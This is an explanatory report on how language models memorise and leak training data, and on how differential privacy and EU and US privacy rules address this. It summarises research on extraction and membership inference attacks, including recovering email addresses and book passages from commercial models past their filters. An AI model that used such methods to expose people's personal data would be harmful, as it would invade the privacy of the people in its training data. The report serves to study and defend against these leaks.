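# Privacy rules for AI training data in the US and EU, and what differential privacy can show

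## How models leak training data, and which rules apply

AI developers train their models on very large collections of text, images and records, and much of that material is about real people. Web pages can contain names, addresses and CVs, and hospital notes contain diagnoses. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from such material to predict the next word of a text. In the process, it can retain pieces of the training text, which may later appear in its replies to users.

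The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes voluntary guidance for developers. The European Union has two binding laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of personal data in general, and the AI Act, which regulates AI models and systems. Differential privacy is a way of training models that sets a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can reveal about any one record or person in the training data.

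### From a web page or a hospital record to a reply

A CV posted on a personal website can end up in AI training data. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives much of the web, copies the page. Dataset builders then extract images and captions from the archive, filter them and publish the result, which developers download to train models. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) traced this process for DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. They found credit card and passport numbers in it, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show CVs. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but the researchers estimated that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images.

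If the woman deletes her page, any caption text from it stays in CommonPool, because its makers distribute copies of the captions but only links to the images. Companies often keep their training data secret, so it is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool. But CommonPool overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an older collection used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

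Hospital records can enter a model more directly, when a hospital takes a general model and trains it further on its own patients' notes, a step called fine-tuning. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. (Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.) Fine-tuning raised the share of cases in which the model's first diagnosis was right from 48.6% to 54.8%. The fine-tuned model also reproduced 3,192 items of identifying health information across 10,000 replies, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

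Li and colleagues deliberately left the patients' identities in the records to see how much the model would retain. A hospital would normally remove them first, but that only partly protects patients. When the team read 200 replies that overlapped with the source notes, they found 30 identifying details that their automatic detection tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of alcohol abuse or a death in the family, that fall outside the standard definition of identifying information.

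### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

The names had stayed in the fine-tuned model's weights. Researchers call this memorisation. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) defines it as the retention of specific training examples, rather than the general patterns that a developer wants the model to learn. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model that suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough has learned a general medical pattern. But it has memorised a patient's data if it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee only because that patient had the disease in the training data.

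When a model correctly predicts a patient's diagnosis, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it memorised the patient's record or made a good inference. Tonekaboni and colleagues studied this in a model trained on coded, de-identified hospital records. Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody for a sensitive diagnosis. Given the first 50 entries of a record, it flagged 202 cases for a mental health condition and was right in about 72% of them, though some of those correct predictions will be ordinary medical inference. To look for memorisation, the researchers changed the patient's age in the prompt (the input a user supplies) and checked whether the model still predicted the sensitive diagnosis. A prediction that depends on one exact age suggests that the model memorised one person's record.

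According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, and text that is repeated, rare or unique is especially prone to being memorised. The repeated copies need not be exact, so a CV that its owner posted with small changes on four job sites is probably at more risk than one that appeared once.

Extraction means recovering training data from a model or its outputs. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from memorisation, which concerns what the model's weights encode. The usual test gives the model the first half of a 100-token passage from the training data (tokens are words or pieces of words) and counts a success if the model returns the second half word for word.

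Extraction sometimes needs far less help than that. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-J-6B, an older open model, a blank email header 5,000 times, and the replies contained on average 374 distinct email addresses from its training data. The paper checked the addresses against that data, because a model that has to supply an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one. Results without such a check deserve caution. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.2 for details of 28 public figures and reports a precise birthday every time and a home address at a rate of 54%. It describes the addresses only as "consistent", which doesn't establish that they were correct.

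Membership inference means working out whether a given person's data, or a given record, was in a model's training set. If a model was trained only on the records of one addiction clinic, anyone who can show that a certain man's record was among them has learned that he was a patient there, even if the model never reproduces any of the record. The attacker has to know something about the man beforehand, which limits the threat, but as Tonekaboni and colleagues point out, a successful attack can reveal where someone received care.

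The method relies on models' tendency to assign higher probability to text from their training data than to comparable new text. In the strongest versions, the attacker trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this approach by training more than 4,000 models of up to about a billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored below 0.7 under normal training conditions. When a small model trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

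Repetition of that kind is common in fine-tuning. In the Yale study, diagnostic accuracy peaked after seven passes through the records. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership inference attacks are markedly more effective on fine-tuned models than on the original web-scale training, where most do no better than chance. Membership inference is therefore a greater risk to the hospital patient than to the woman with the CV. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so showing that a model resists one attack is little evidence that it resists the other.

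### Extraction from GPT-2 to recent models

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, could reproduce passages from its training data. Carlini and colleagues let the model generate text freely, picked out passages to which it gave abnormally high probability compared with other measures of likelihood, and confirmed the matches with OpenAI. Many researchers at the time had assumed that large language models leak very little, because they associated memorisation with overfitting (doing much better on training data than on new text), and large models hardly overfit.

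Schneier (2021), in *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2*, reports that Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, inspected 1,800 of them and found verbatim training text in 604. The team chose those 1,800 because they looked suspicious, so the one-third share is not GPT-2's overall leak rate. One extracted passage contained an individual's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already public as contact information for a software project, but Carlini and colleagues still count this as a privacy harm because the model reproduced them outside the context for which someone had shared them. They also found that larger models leaked more.

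GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and no training in how to handle requests. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) studied three recent open models that had such training, the largest of them DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion parameters. Zhang and Mireshghallah took 200 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, the internal emails of a US energy company, which a federal regulator released during an investigation. They left out any address that follows a standard pattern from the name, and invented 100 employees as a control.

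Given a name, DeepSeek-V3.1 returned the right email address in at least one of several attempts for 15.5% of the real people. Zhang and Mireshghallah then trained it further by rewarding correct answers to factual questions that contained no email addresses, and the share rose to 37%. For the two smaller models, it rose from 5% to 13.5% and from 0.5% to 5%. The models never produced the invented addresses, so a greater willingness to guess does not explain the rise. DeepSeek's refusal rate did not change, so a developer who checked only refusals and general ability before release would have missed the increase.

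There are reasons to read the figures narrowly. They cover one type of data from one corpus, which researchers have used for two decades, so an ordinary person's address may be harder to recover. The reported recall comes from the training checkpoint where it was highest. The paper also describes the extra questions as free of personal information, but its sample question asks for a named person's birthday.

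Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that most reported leakage is guesswork from the prompt. For example, a model given a name may combine the first name and surname into a Gmail address, which is sometimes correct. Across 32 languages, recovery fell to near zero once they excluded prompts that gave away much of the answer. This is a fair criticism of many earlier results, but Zhang and Mireshghallah had removed the guessable addresses, and the models Luo and colleagues tested had at most 13 billion parameters. Both findings may well be right, with smaller models mostly guessing and the largest ones remembering more, but three models that differ in design and training data are not enough to establish how much size matters.

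Filters and refusals in commercial chatbots act on replies but leave the memorised data in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues recovered long passages of books from four commercial systems of 2025. They got about 96% of a Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from one system and 4% of it from another. Most of their attempts on other books yielded 10% or less. A famous novel is much easier to extract than one person's address because many copies and quotations of it are online, so the result is stronger evidence that the filters are weak than that any individual is at risk.

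### Who makes the rules, and with what force

*Beyond Disclosure* notes that NIST includes attacks that exploit memorisation in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. NIST's publications on the subject are voluntary. A customer may require a company to follow them by contract, but NIST does not fine developers who ignore them. Binding US privacy law comes partly from the states. Hong and colleagues review the California and Oregon statutes, which both give residents rights to see and delete their data but exclude much of what people have made public themselves.

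The GDPR has no such exclusion. It applies to personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whatever the source, so the woman's CV is personal data on her website, in the archive and in the training set. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A hospital that decides to fine-tune a model on its notes is a controller, and a developer who decides to train on scraped pages normally is too. The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, political opinion or sexual orientation, unless a specific condition applies, such as explicit consent.

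The GDPR and the AI Act are both EU regulations, which bind directly in every member state. The AI Act sets rules by level of risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it bans some practices and regulates high-risk uses, which include sorting CVs and scoring credit. Compliance with the Act is mandatory, but the Commission, the EU's executive, also runs a voluntary AI Pact, in which it invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations.

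National privacy regulators enforce the GDPR by investigating companies, ordering changes and imposing fines. They sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose guidance interprets the GDPR but does not have the force of law. Departing from that guidance is still risky, because the regulators who wrote it will judge a developer's conduct. The board can also issue binding decisions in disputes between regulators, as it did in 2021 over the Irish regulator's draft ruling on WhatsApp. Its central text for AI developers is Opinion 28/2024, on personal data in AI models.

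The GDPR covers pseudonymised data but not anonymous data, as the EDPB's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* page explains. Anonymous data do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymised data lack direct identifiers, but someone with additional information can still attribute them to a person. A hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key has pseudonymised its records, so the GDPR still applies when it trains a model on them. A separate legal test determines whether the resulting model is anonymous.

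These definitions are under negotiation. The EU is revising the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the present definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing text applies until they reach a deal with the European Parliament.

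Differential privacy acts earlier than any filter, because it limits how much a single record can influence the model's weights. But it is a mathematical guarantee about a training procedure, while the GDPR concerns identifiable people and organisations' accountability for how they use data. This raises the question of whether such a guarantee can meet a legal requirement in the EU or satisfy a recommendation in the United States.

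## What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose an addiction clinic trains a model on its patients' records, and one patient wants to know what the model could reveal about him. Differential privacy requires that training be nearly as likely to produce any given model with his record as without it. The model then can't depend heavily on his record, and nobody who inspects it can tell with much confidence whether his record was used.

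### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues published the idea in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. They were writing about statistics drawn from databases, not about AI, and they called the property ε-indistinguishability. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, added a second number, δ. In that form, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

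Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- **M** is the procedure, here the whole training run, and M(D) is the model that comes out when the developer trains on D.
- **D and D′** are neighbours, meaning that they are identical except for one unit of data, such as one patient's record, which is in one dataset and missing from the other.
- **S** is any collection of outputs that someone might care about, for instance all the models that complete the man's name with his diagnosis.
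- **Pr** is a probability over the random choices made during training. The data themselves are fixed.
- **e^ε** is the largest factor by which the two probabilities can differ, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, and the record makes no difference at all.
- **δ** is a small allowance for outputs that break the limit set by ε.

The formula also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much the record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

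*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post by a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, gives the example of a survey on drug use. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then says yes with probability 75% and anyone else with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A single yes proves little about the person who gave it, but the survey can still estimate the share of people who use drugs. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of the yeses and 250 of the noes are random, which leaves about 150 yeses among 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

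A small ε means little unless δ is also tiny. *Almost differential privacy* describes a program that satisfies the definition with ε = 0 but returns the entire database with probability δ, and the number 42 otherwise. The usual advice is to set δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data, because the chance that somebody's data leaks is about n × δ in the worst case. For 10,000 patient records, as in the Yale study, δ = 0.00001 would make that worst-case chance about 10%.

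Reading δ as the probability of disaster is only an approximation, as Ted admits in *The privacy loss random variable*. A procedure that stays within the ε limit with probability 1 − δ satisfies the definition, but *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* points out that a procedure can satisfy the definition without meeting that condition. Failures are also less severe with the Gaussian (bell-curve) noise used in training than with the 42 program, because an unlucky training run usually exceeds ε by a little and does not expose a whole record. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) proves that the (ε, δ) version gives much the same assurance as the pure one if δ is small enough.

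### What epsilon means for an attacker

An attacker who wants to know whether the man was a patient starts with some estimate of the odds that he was. After seeing the model, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to multiply those odds by the probability of this model if the man's record was in the data, divided by its probability if the record was not. Pure differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, as *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* explains. At ε = 2 the cap is 7.39, so an attacker who starts with a belief of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, can end with odds of at most 7.39 to 99, a belief of 6.9%.

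The table gives the highest belief the attacker can reach from three starting points.

| ε | Cap on the ratio (e^ε) | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

These limits hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, but they loosen exponentially as ε increases. At ε = 1, the attacker who initially saw a 1% chance that the man was a patient is still almost sure that he was not. At ε = 8, the same attacker could end up almost sure that he was. The traditional rule of thumb is to keep ε at 1 or below, according to slides by Near, Darais and colleagues on NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*.

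The same cap applies to an attack's error rates. At ε = 1, a membership inference attack that flags 1% of the people who were not in the data can flag at most 2.7% of the people who were.

All of these figures are upper bounds, and real attacks may fall far short of them. Hayes and colleagues' attacks were only moderately successful, even against models trained without differential privacy. A model trained at ε = 8 may therefore resist real membership inference quite well, but only testing could show this, because the proof rules out almost nothing about membership at that level.

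An attacker trying to extract a rare detail starts with a far lower chance of success than one guessing whether a record was in the training data. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) derives limits for extraction attacks from the privacy parameters and the attacker's chance of succeeding without seeing the output. For example, a blind guess at a random ten-digit number that appears in only one record is right once in ten billion tries. At ε = 8 and δ = 0, access to the model can multiply that chance by at most 2,981, to about 3 in ten million. Raising δ to 0.00001 weakens the limit to about 1 in 100,000, because δ is added to it. So a guarantee too loose to limit membership inference much can still make word-for-word recovery of a long, unpredictable secret very unlikely.

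### The unit of privacy

The definition doesn't specify what one unit of data is, so the developer has to choose. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, illustrates the choice with a collection of emails. D and D′ differ by one email if the unit is example-level, and by every email that one person sent if it is user-level. The guide recommends user-level or larger units whenever possible, though it notes that very large units make differential privacy much harder to achieve.

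*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains that smaller privacy units can protect a person less because one person's examples often share features. If thirty notes in a patient's file mention his addiction, a note-level guarantee limits what the model learns from any one note, but the model could still learn about the addiction from the other 29.

Text raises a further difficulty because developers usually cut it into fixed-length sequences for training. A sequence might hold half of one patient's note or the notes of three patients. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) therefore suggests choosing a meaningful unit, such as a sentence, a paragraph, a document or a user. Two developers can both report ε = 2 even if one protects only a few hundred words and the other protects all of a person's text in the training data.

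User-level protection has a gap when it assigns each record to its author, because what others write about a person doesn't count as that person's data. If a colleague's email describes a woman's illness, that email stays in the dataset when her own emails are removed. *How to DP-fy Your Data* mentions "multi-attribution" units, in which one record can count as the data of several users, but someone still has to work out whom each record concerns, which is hard for scraped web pages.

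The value of ε also depends on how neighbouring datasets differ. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues replaced one record to form D′ in their 2006 paper, but added or removed one in the 2017 journal version. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove rule may have an ε as high as 2 under the replacement rule. A figure for ε is therefore ambiguous unless the developer also states the rule, the unit and δ.

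### Copies, repeated releases and later use

Several properties follow from the definition, and Dwork and colleagues prove them in a few lines each.

Group privacy covers people who have more than one record. If a guarantee holds at ε for one record, then in the pure case it holds at kε for any k records together, because removing each record changes the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. If the training set contains all four copies of the CV that the woman posted on four job sites, and the guarantee is ε = 1 per record, her protection is only ε = 4. An attacker who starts with 1% confidence could then reach about 36%, compared with at most 2.7% if the set contained a single copy. In the (ε, δ) version, δ also grows, by a factor of about 31 in this example, while ε grows by a factor of 4.

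Composition describes how the guarantee weakens when the same data is used repeatedly. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each release a result at ε, someone in both datasets has a guarantee of 2ε. In general the values of ε add up, and *Our Data, Ourselves* proves that the values of δ do too. A clinic that retrains its model every month at ε = 1 and releases each version reaches ε = 12 after a year for a patient whose record was included throughout. More refined ways of calculating the total can give a lower figure, but it always grows with use.

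The post-processing property means that anything computed from the output, without using the original data again, causes no further privacy loss. For a trained model, this covers every reply it produces and any copy that somebody compresses or trains further on unrelated data. The guarantee still holds if the developer publishes the weights and an attacker spends years on them using methods not yet invented. In *Differential privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers, Wood, Altman and colleagues (2018) give this protection against unforeseen attacks as one of differential privacy's main attractions. Further training on the same patients' records does use the original data again, so it adds to the total privacy loss.

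### Training with DP-SGD

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues showed how to train a neural network under this guarantee in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Their method limits the influence of each record at every step of training. Training normally and adding noise to the finished weights would ruin the model, because nobody has a good general bound on how much one record can change those weights, and the noise would have to be large enough for the worst case.

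Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error would change with each weight. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps thousands of times. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows.

1. **Sample.** Pick a random batch, giving every example in the dataset the same small probability q of being included.
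2. **Clip.** Compute a separate gradient for each example and measure its length. If the length is above a limit C, scale the gradient down to length C. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to every number in the sum. Divide by the expected batch size.
4. **Update.** Move the weights a small step against the noisy average.
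5. **Account.** Record the privacy cost of the step, and at the end convert the total into ε and δ.

In a small example, a model has only two weights, the limit is C = 1 and the batch has two patients. The first patient's gradient is (3, 4), whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping divides the gradient by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). The second patient's gradient is (0, 0.5), which is already within the limit. The sum is (0.6, 1.3). With σ = 1, the noise might be (0.5, −0.9), which makes the noisy sum (1.1, 0.4) and the average (0.55, 0.2). At a learning rate of 0.1, the computer subtracts 0.055 from one weight and 0.02 from the other.

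Removing the first patient from the batch would move the sum before noise by a distance of exactly 1. Clipping ensures that no patient can move it further, so the developer knows in advance how much noise will hide any one patient's contribution. Without clipping, a very unusual patient's gradient might have a length of 500, and noise on the scale of 1 would not hide it.

In a batch of two, the noise is much larger than the signal. Abadi and colleagues used batches of 600 in their tests on handwritten digits, with σ between 2 and 8. With σ = 4, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation four times the most that any one example can add to the sum. Averaging over 600 examples reduces that standard deviation to less than 1% of C.

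The clipping threshold C has no direct effect on ε, because the noise grows in proportion to C. *Lap2* (2026), which builds on DP-SGD, notes this separation between clipping and privacy accounting. But C does affect how well the model learns. If C is too low, the average of the clipped gradients can point in a very different direction from the true gradient, and if it is too high, the noise is larger than necessary.

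### Adding up the privacy cost

Abadi and colleagues made their largest advance in accounting for privacy loss. Random sampling reduces the privacy loss of each step roughly in proportion to a record's chance of being in the batch, because a record with a 1% chance usually has no influence on that step. But training takes thousands of steps, and simply adding up their privacy losses soon gives a total too large to be useful.

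Abadi and colleagues defined the privacy loss of an output as the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under D and its probability under D′. This loss is random because it depends on the noise. Some steps reveal more than others by chance, but thousands of steps are very unlikely to all have a high loss. The researchers' "moments accountant" tracks the spread of the loss at each step using quantities that can be added across steps. It then uses their sum to calculate how likely the total loss is to exceed ε, which gives δ.

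With q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the new method gave an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training. With 40,000 steps, the figures were 2.55 and 24.22. Both methods describe the same trained model, so a reported ε is an upper bound on the leak that depends partly on how tight the proof is. Researchers have since tightened the bounds further with tools such as Rényi differential privacy, which *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) surveys.

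The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the training method, has the model's weights and controls all the other training data. The privacy calculation also treats every noisy update as public, so publishing intermediate versions of the model from the same run does not weaken the guarantee. A developer can protect users instead of examples by sampling users at each step and clipping each user's combined contribution. Researchers soon applied the method to language models.

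The actual privacy loss can differ from the reported one because of how training batches are formed. The proof in the 2016 paper by Abadi and colleagues assumes that each example enters each batch independently at random. As they acknowledge, developers commonly shuffle the data once and cut it into batches for efficiency, which the proof does not strictly cover.

DP-SGD is very sensitive to its settings, including the clipping threshold C, the noise level σ and the batch size, so developers tend to try many combinations. Each trial on the private data adds to the privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues suggest adding up the losses from all the trials, or using a tighter bound that applies when only the best model matters. A developer who counts only the final run reports too small an ε.

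### What the guarantee leaves out

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the guarantee as a promise to the person that they "will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting others use their data. The promise covers the use of that person's data, not everything that someone might learn about them. The book gives the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may raise his premium as a result, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so this is not a leak under differential privacy. Similarly, a model trained with differential privacy can still infer from a patient's prescriptions that he probably has an addiction, if that pattern holds across many patients. The guarantee does not protect him from this inference, though he may reasonably object to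 it.

Differential privacy also doesn't protect the training set. The clinic still holds the original records, which a thief could copy in full from its server. Near and colleagues list this among the hazards of relying on differential privacy.

The mathematical guarantee of differential privacy doesn't depend on where the data came from. The proof takes the dataset as given, so it is the same whether patients consented to the use of their records or somebody stole them. It is a legal question whether the developer was allowed to collect the data and train on them, and whether the finished model counts as anonymous.

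Differential privacy only limits how much more likely an output becomes because of one unit of training data; it does not ensure that the output is true. A model trained with DP-SGD can still invent a conviction or a diagnosis for a named person, or guess an email address correctly.

The guarantee also covers only the data that went through the private procedure. In some of their image experiments, Abadi and colleagues first trained part of the network normally on a dataset they treated as public, then used DP-SGD for the rest. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama 3 with DP-SGD protects its patients' records, but not the people whose web pages were used to train Llama 3. Nor does the guarantee cover text that a user pastes into a prompt.

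### How it differs from other safeguards

Deduplication removes repeated passages before training. This lowers the risk of memorisation but sets no limit on what the model retains from a passage that appears once. It works well with differential privacy. If the developer deletes three of the four copies of the woman's CV, the limit on her privacy loss falls from 4ε to ε. Near-copies are harder to find, and each one that remains counts as another record.

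Output filters, which block certain replies, offer no protection once someone has a copy of the model. Dwork and Roth discuss an older version of the same idea, in which a database refuses any question whose answer would expose someone. A refusal can itself reveal information. If a chatbot declines to discuss one man's health but says it knows nothing about his neighbour's, the difference suggests that it knows something about the first man. Dwork and Roth add that if questions can be asked in a rich enough language, there may be no procedure that can decide which pairs of answers would expose someone when combined.

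The details that pseudonymisation leaves in a record are often enough to identify someone. Dwork and Roth recall that the governor of Massachusetts could be identified in "anonymised" medical data using public voter records, and that Netflix subscribers could be identified using film ratings they had posted on the website IMDb. The guarantee of differential privacy holds no matter what other data an attacker has. However, a pseudonymised dataset lets researchers inspect individual records, which a differentially private model cannot do.

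In federated learning, phones or hospitals keep their own data, compute updates to a shared model and send only the updates to a central server. This means fewer places hold raw data, but the updates are still derived from that data, and the finished model can memorise training data like any other model. Developers can add differential privacy to federated learning. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) credits McMahan and colleagues with showing that this combination can give user-level guarantees at an acceptable loss of accuracy.

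Encryption keeps data from people who lack the key, and some forms of it let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. But the result reveals as much as it would have without encryption. *Our Data, Ourselves* combines encryption with differential privacy. Participants use cryptography to add up their data without a trusted administrator, and together they generate random noise that makes the published sum differentially private. If a hospital trains a model on patient records, encryption protects the records on its servers from a thief, and DP-SGD limits what a user of the model can learn about any one record.

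## What "privacy-enhanced" means in US guidance

Under NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the main US guidance on AI, a trustworthy AI system should be "privacy-enhanced". The term covers much more than leaks from a model, and the framework sets no threshold for meeting it. A developer who trains with DP-SGD can state ε, δ and the unit of privacy, but the framework does not call for any of the three.

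### One of seven characteristics

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, lists "privacy-enhanced" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The others are reliability, safety, resilience to attacks and failures, transparency about how the system works and who is accountable for it, explainability, and fairness. NIST describes privacy as the norms and practices that help protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity. These may shield people from intrusion, limit how much others observe them, or let them control parts of their identity, such as their data and reputation.

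NIST writes that two kinds of technical methods "can support" a privacy-enhanced design, so a developer may follow the framework without using any particular method. The first is privacy-enhancing technologies, which include differential privacy, though the chapter's privacy passage doesn't name it. The second is data minimisation, such as removing identifiers or reporting only totals.

Differential privacy helps with confidentiality but does little for control. It limits what a model reveals about any one record, but someone whose CV is in the training set has no more say over its use if the developer trains with DP-SGD. NIST also warns that AI systems can use inference to identify people or learn private facts about them. Differential privacy permits such inferences when they rest on patterns across many people, so a model with a very small ε could still pose a privacy risk in NIST's sense.

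NIST acknowledges in the framework that privacy-enhancing techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. It also mentions a possible conflict between privacy and interpretability. Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST suggests that tracing a system's decisions to subsets of the training data can help with accountability. A strong privacy guarantee for each patient leaves little that can be traced to any one patient.

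NIST doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for privacy. It wants people to use their judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds, and to settle trade-offs in a transparent and justifiable way. One hospital could choose ε = 1, another ε = 8 and a third no differential privacy, and each could say that it had followed the framework.

### What Measure 2.10 asks for

The framework's four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation identifies its risks under Map and assesses them under Measure. Under Measure 2.10, it should examine and document the privacy risk it identified under Map. A developer who never listed memorisation as a risk under Map therefore has no reason to test for it under Measure 2.10.

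NIST also suggests in its online Playbook that developers document how they collect, use and disclose sensitive personal information, control access to training sets that contain it, and watch for internal queries that single out one person's record. Its suggestions include monitoring whether the system discloses or infers sensitive attributes.

The Playbook suggests measuring how easily someone could identify people in the data, and gives k-anonymity as an example. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it, such as age, sex and postcode, fits at least k people. Suppose a table of medical records has five rows for men aged 36 in the same postcode. A neighbour who knows that one of these men is in the table can't tell which row is his, but if all five rows list tuberculosis, the neighbour still learns his diagnosis. The Playbook also includes two measures that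 address this weakness, l-diversity and t-closeness. L-diversity requires several different diagnoses within each group of rows that share the same identifying details, and t-closeness requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table.

All three measures suit tables with fixed columns. They are hard to apply to free-text notes, where almost any phrase might identify someone. They also describe the data before training, so they can't show what a model retained.

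The Playbook's list mentions differential privacy twice. NIST recommends it "when publicly sharing dataset information", which fits a hospital publishing statistics better than one training a model. NIST also advises developers to work with privacy experts, users and others to find the best differential privacy metrics for their setting. The Playbook gives no value for ε. NIST gives advice on judging differential privacy guarantees in a separate publication, SP 800-226.

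The rest of Measure 2.10 consists of questions for the organisation to answer on record: whether the dataset contains sensitive or confidential information, whether it could expose people to harm or legal action, and what the organisation did about that risk. A developer could answer these questions honestly and still release a model that leaks training data. The answers would then mainly help people investigating the leak.

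### What the Generative AI Profile adds on training data

In July 2024, NIST published a companion to the framework, the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which deals directly with memorisation. NIST notes that attackers have made language models reveal sensitive information from their training data, and that this may be possible even for data that appear in only a few training samples. It adds that most developers don't disclose their data sources, so people often can't find out whether a model was trained on information about them.

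The profile also covers harm that doesn't involve a leak. A model may correctly infer something sensitive by combining scattered facts that don't reveal it individually. NIST notes that a wrong inference can also hurt someone, for example if an employer acts on it.

Several of the suggested actions concern training data:

- Document how the training data were selected, and set policies for collecting and keeping them.
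- Check whether the use of sensitive training data is consistent with applicable laws.
- Attack the model to see whether it outputs training samples or allows membership inference, an exercise known as red-teaming.
- Check the model's outputs for personal information, both before release and periodically afterwards.
- Record how a pre-trained model was adapted, and assess its risks again after fine-tuning.

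The red-teaming action is the most useful of these for a developer worried about leaks, because it calls for testing the finished model. But the profile doesn't specify which attacks to run, how many attempts to make or what success rate would be too high. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, and it tags this one with intellectual property, information integrity and "human-AI configuration", but not data privacy. It tags the removal of duplicate training samples with bias and overly uniform output, although duplicates also increase memorisation. A compliance team that selected only the actions tagged "data privacy" would miss both actions.

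In the profile's section on evaluations that involve human subjects, NIST suggests using differential privacy, anonymisation or another privacy-enhancing technology to make it harder to link AI-generated content back to those people. This is not a recommendation to train models with DP-SGD.

### Where the texts stand in December 2026

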